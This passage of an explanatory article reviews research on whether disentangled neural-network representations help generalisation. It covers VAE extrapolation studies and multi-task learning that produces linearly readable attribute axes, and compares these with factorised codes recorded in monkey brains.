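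Two of the researchers, Francesco Locatello and Olivier Bachem, had also worked on the study that found no such advantage. The tasks may explain the different results. The earlier study trained readouts to recover the attributes themselves, which is easy from many kinds of code. The puzzles require a network to compare several attributes across several pictures, which is probably harder if each number in the code mixes attributes.

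There are other favourable results, especially in reinforcement learning. Burgess and colleagues cite work in which β-VAE representations helped agents transfer what they had learned, including from simulations to real robots. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues add that agents which learned to control separate attributes, such as an object's position, could reuse those skills to stack objects. Such gains can be credited to separate axes only if the representation used for comparison kept the same information.

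Tests on new combinations of attributes were less encouraging. In 2021, Milton Montero and colleagues trained VAEs on simple images with some combinations left out, then tested whether the networks could redraw images with the missing combinations. The networks succeeded only in the easier cases, no matter how well they had disentangled the attributes. Giving the decoder perfectly disentangled codes did not help.

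In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Lukas Schott and colleagues tested networks on attribute values outside their training range, such as large objects after training on small and medium ones. Disentangling networks extrapolated poorly. To find out why, the researchers gave the readout the true attributes instead of a network's representation. The readout scored an R² above 0.99 on every split of the data, even with the signs of the attributes reversed. It could therefore extrapolate from an accurate representation, but the encoders did not produce one for unfamiliar values.

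This separates two steps that the robot argument treats as one. Suppose an encoder uses one number for arm length and was trained on lengths 1, 2 and 3. If it encodes arms of length 4 as 3, a readout will give 3, and having a separate axis for arm length can't correct the mistake. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes failures of this kind with coloured cubes. Encoders were often wrong about colours missing from the training set, however disentangled they were, and the decoder redrew the cubes in colours from that set.

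Encoders can sometimes handle unseen combinations of familiar values. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), two attributes varied together in the training images, and the networks failed to give them separate units. Yet when the networks received combinations that the correlation had ruled out, the new codes extended the existing arrangement in an orderly way.

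The decoder's design also matters. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) trained VAEs on images in which circles never appeared in the middle. With a standard decoder, the code for position was badly tangled. The spatial broadcast decoder copies the code to every point of the image and adds that point's coordinates, so it does not have to learn how to place things. With this decoder, the VAE handled circles in the middle almost perfectly.

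All these networks were small, and most of the images were simple computer renderings, so the tests are now mainly of historical interest. More recently, *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) similarly reports that networks often fail on new combinations even when their inputs are fully disentangled, because later layers mix the attributes again. The networks memorised their training images and blended them when given a new combination, instead of combining the attributes. Forcing a network to turn each attribute into its own part of the image solved the problem with relatively little data.

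Uselis and colleagues tested large pretrained models and found that those that came closer to having a separate component for each attribute did better on unseen combinations of attributes. They tested readouts from a fixed representation, where separate components ought to help most. Their result is therefore compatible with the failures of the autoencoders, in which an encoder had to represent an unfamiliar image correctly or a decoder had to generate one.

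Separate axes can therefore help a simple readout learn from few examples or handle new combinations, if the encoder still maps the new images to the correct positions.

### Axes that come from learning many tasks

Disentangling networks are trained to find the axes before any task is known. But Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi showed in 2021 that networks can develop similar axes without a special loss, by learning to classify the same inputs in several ways. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues call learning many tasks a biologically plausible alternative to learning by redrawing images, since complex behaviour requires an animal to solve many tasks.

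Pantelis Vafidis and colleagues later gave a mathematical explanation, for networks that gather noisy evidence and have to report accurate probabilities. A small example shows the idea. Let a robot have an estimated arm length a and head width b, each with random error of spread σ. One task is to decide whether the arms are longer than 2, and another is whether arm length and head width add up to more than 5. The correct probabilities are

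P₁ = Φ((a − 2)/σ) and P₂ = Φ((a + b − 5)/(√2 σ)),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If σ is 1, P₁ is 0.84 and P₂ is 0.5, then a must be 3 and a + b must be 5, so b is 2. A network trained only to answer two yes-or-no questions has thus had to keep both measurements. If it computes each probability by applying Φ to a weighted sum of its last hidden layer, a linear probe can read both of them from that layer.

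The result depends on both the tasks and the random error. If both questions were about arm length, the network could discard head width. Without the random error, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the network would only have to represent which side of each boundary the robot was on.

A linearly readable code does not necessarily generalise across conditions. For example, a code with one unit per combination of attributes is linearly readable but does not generalise in this way. Vafidis and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, and found that attribute readouts worked for inputs outside the range used to fit them.

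Similar codes appear in the brains of monkeys that have learned a task with several parts. In 2020, Silvia Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex while monkeys learned how to respond to four pictures and which responses earned a reward. The task switched without warning between two contexts, each with its own rules. The researchers trained readouts to identify variables such as the context in some conditions, then tested them in others. Readouts from all three areas generalised, as did those from the last layer of a network trained by reward on a similar set of tasks.

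The code was factorised, though its directions did not line up with single neurons. It also had a high shattering dimensionality, like the last code in the table of mugs and bowls. According to Higgins and colleagues, the monkeys did better at the task when this arrangement was more pronounced, while ordinary decoding accuracy, which reflects whether the information is there, showed no such relationship. The finding is a correlation, and the variables were contexts, actions and rewards. Nobody has yet trained monkeys on many tasks that depend on pose or colour and run the equivalent test in IT.
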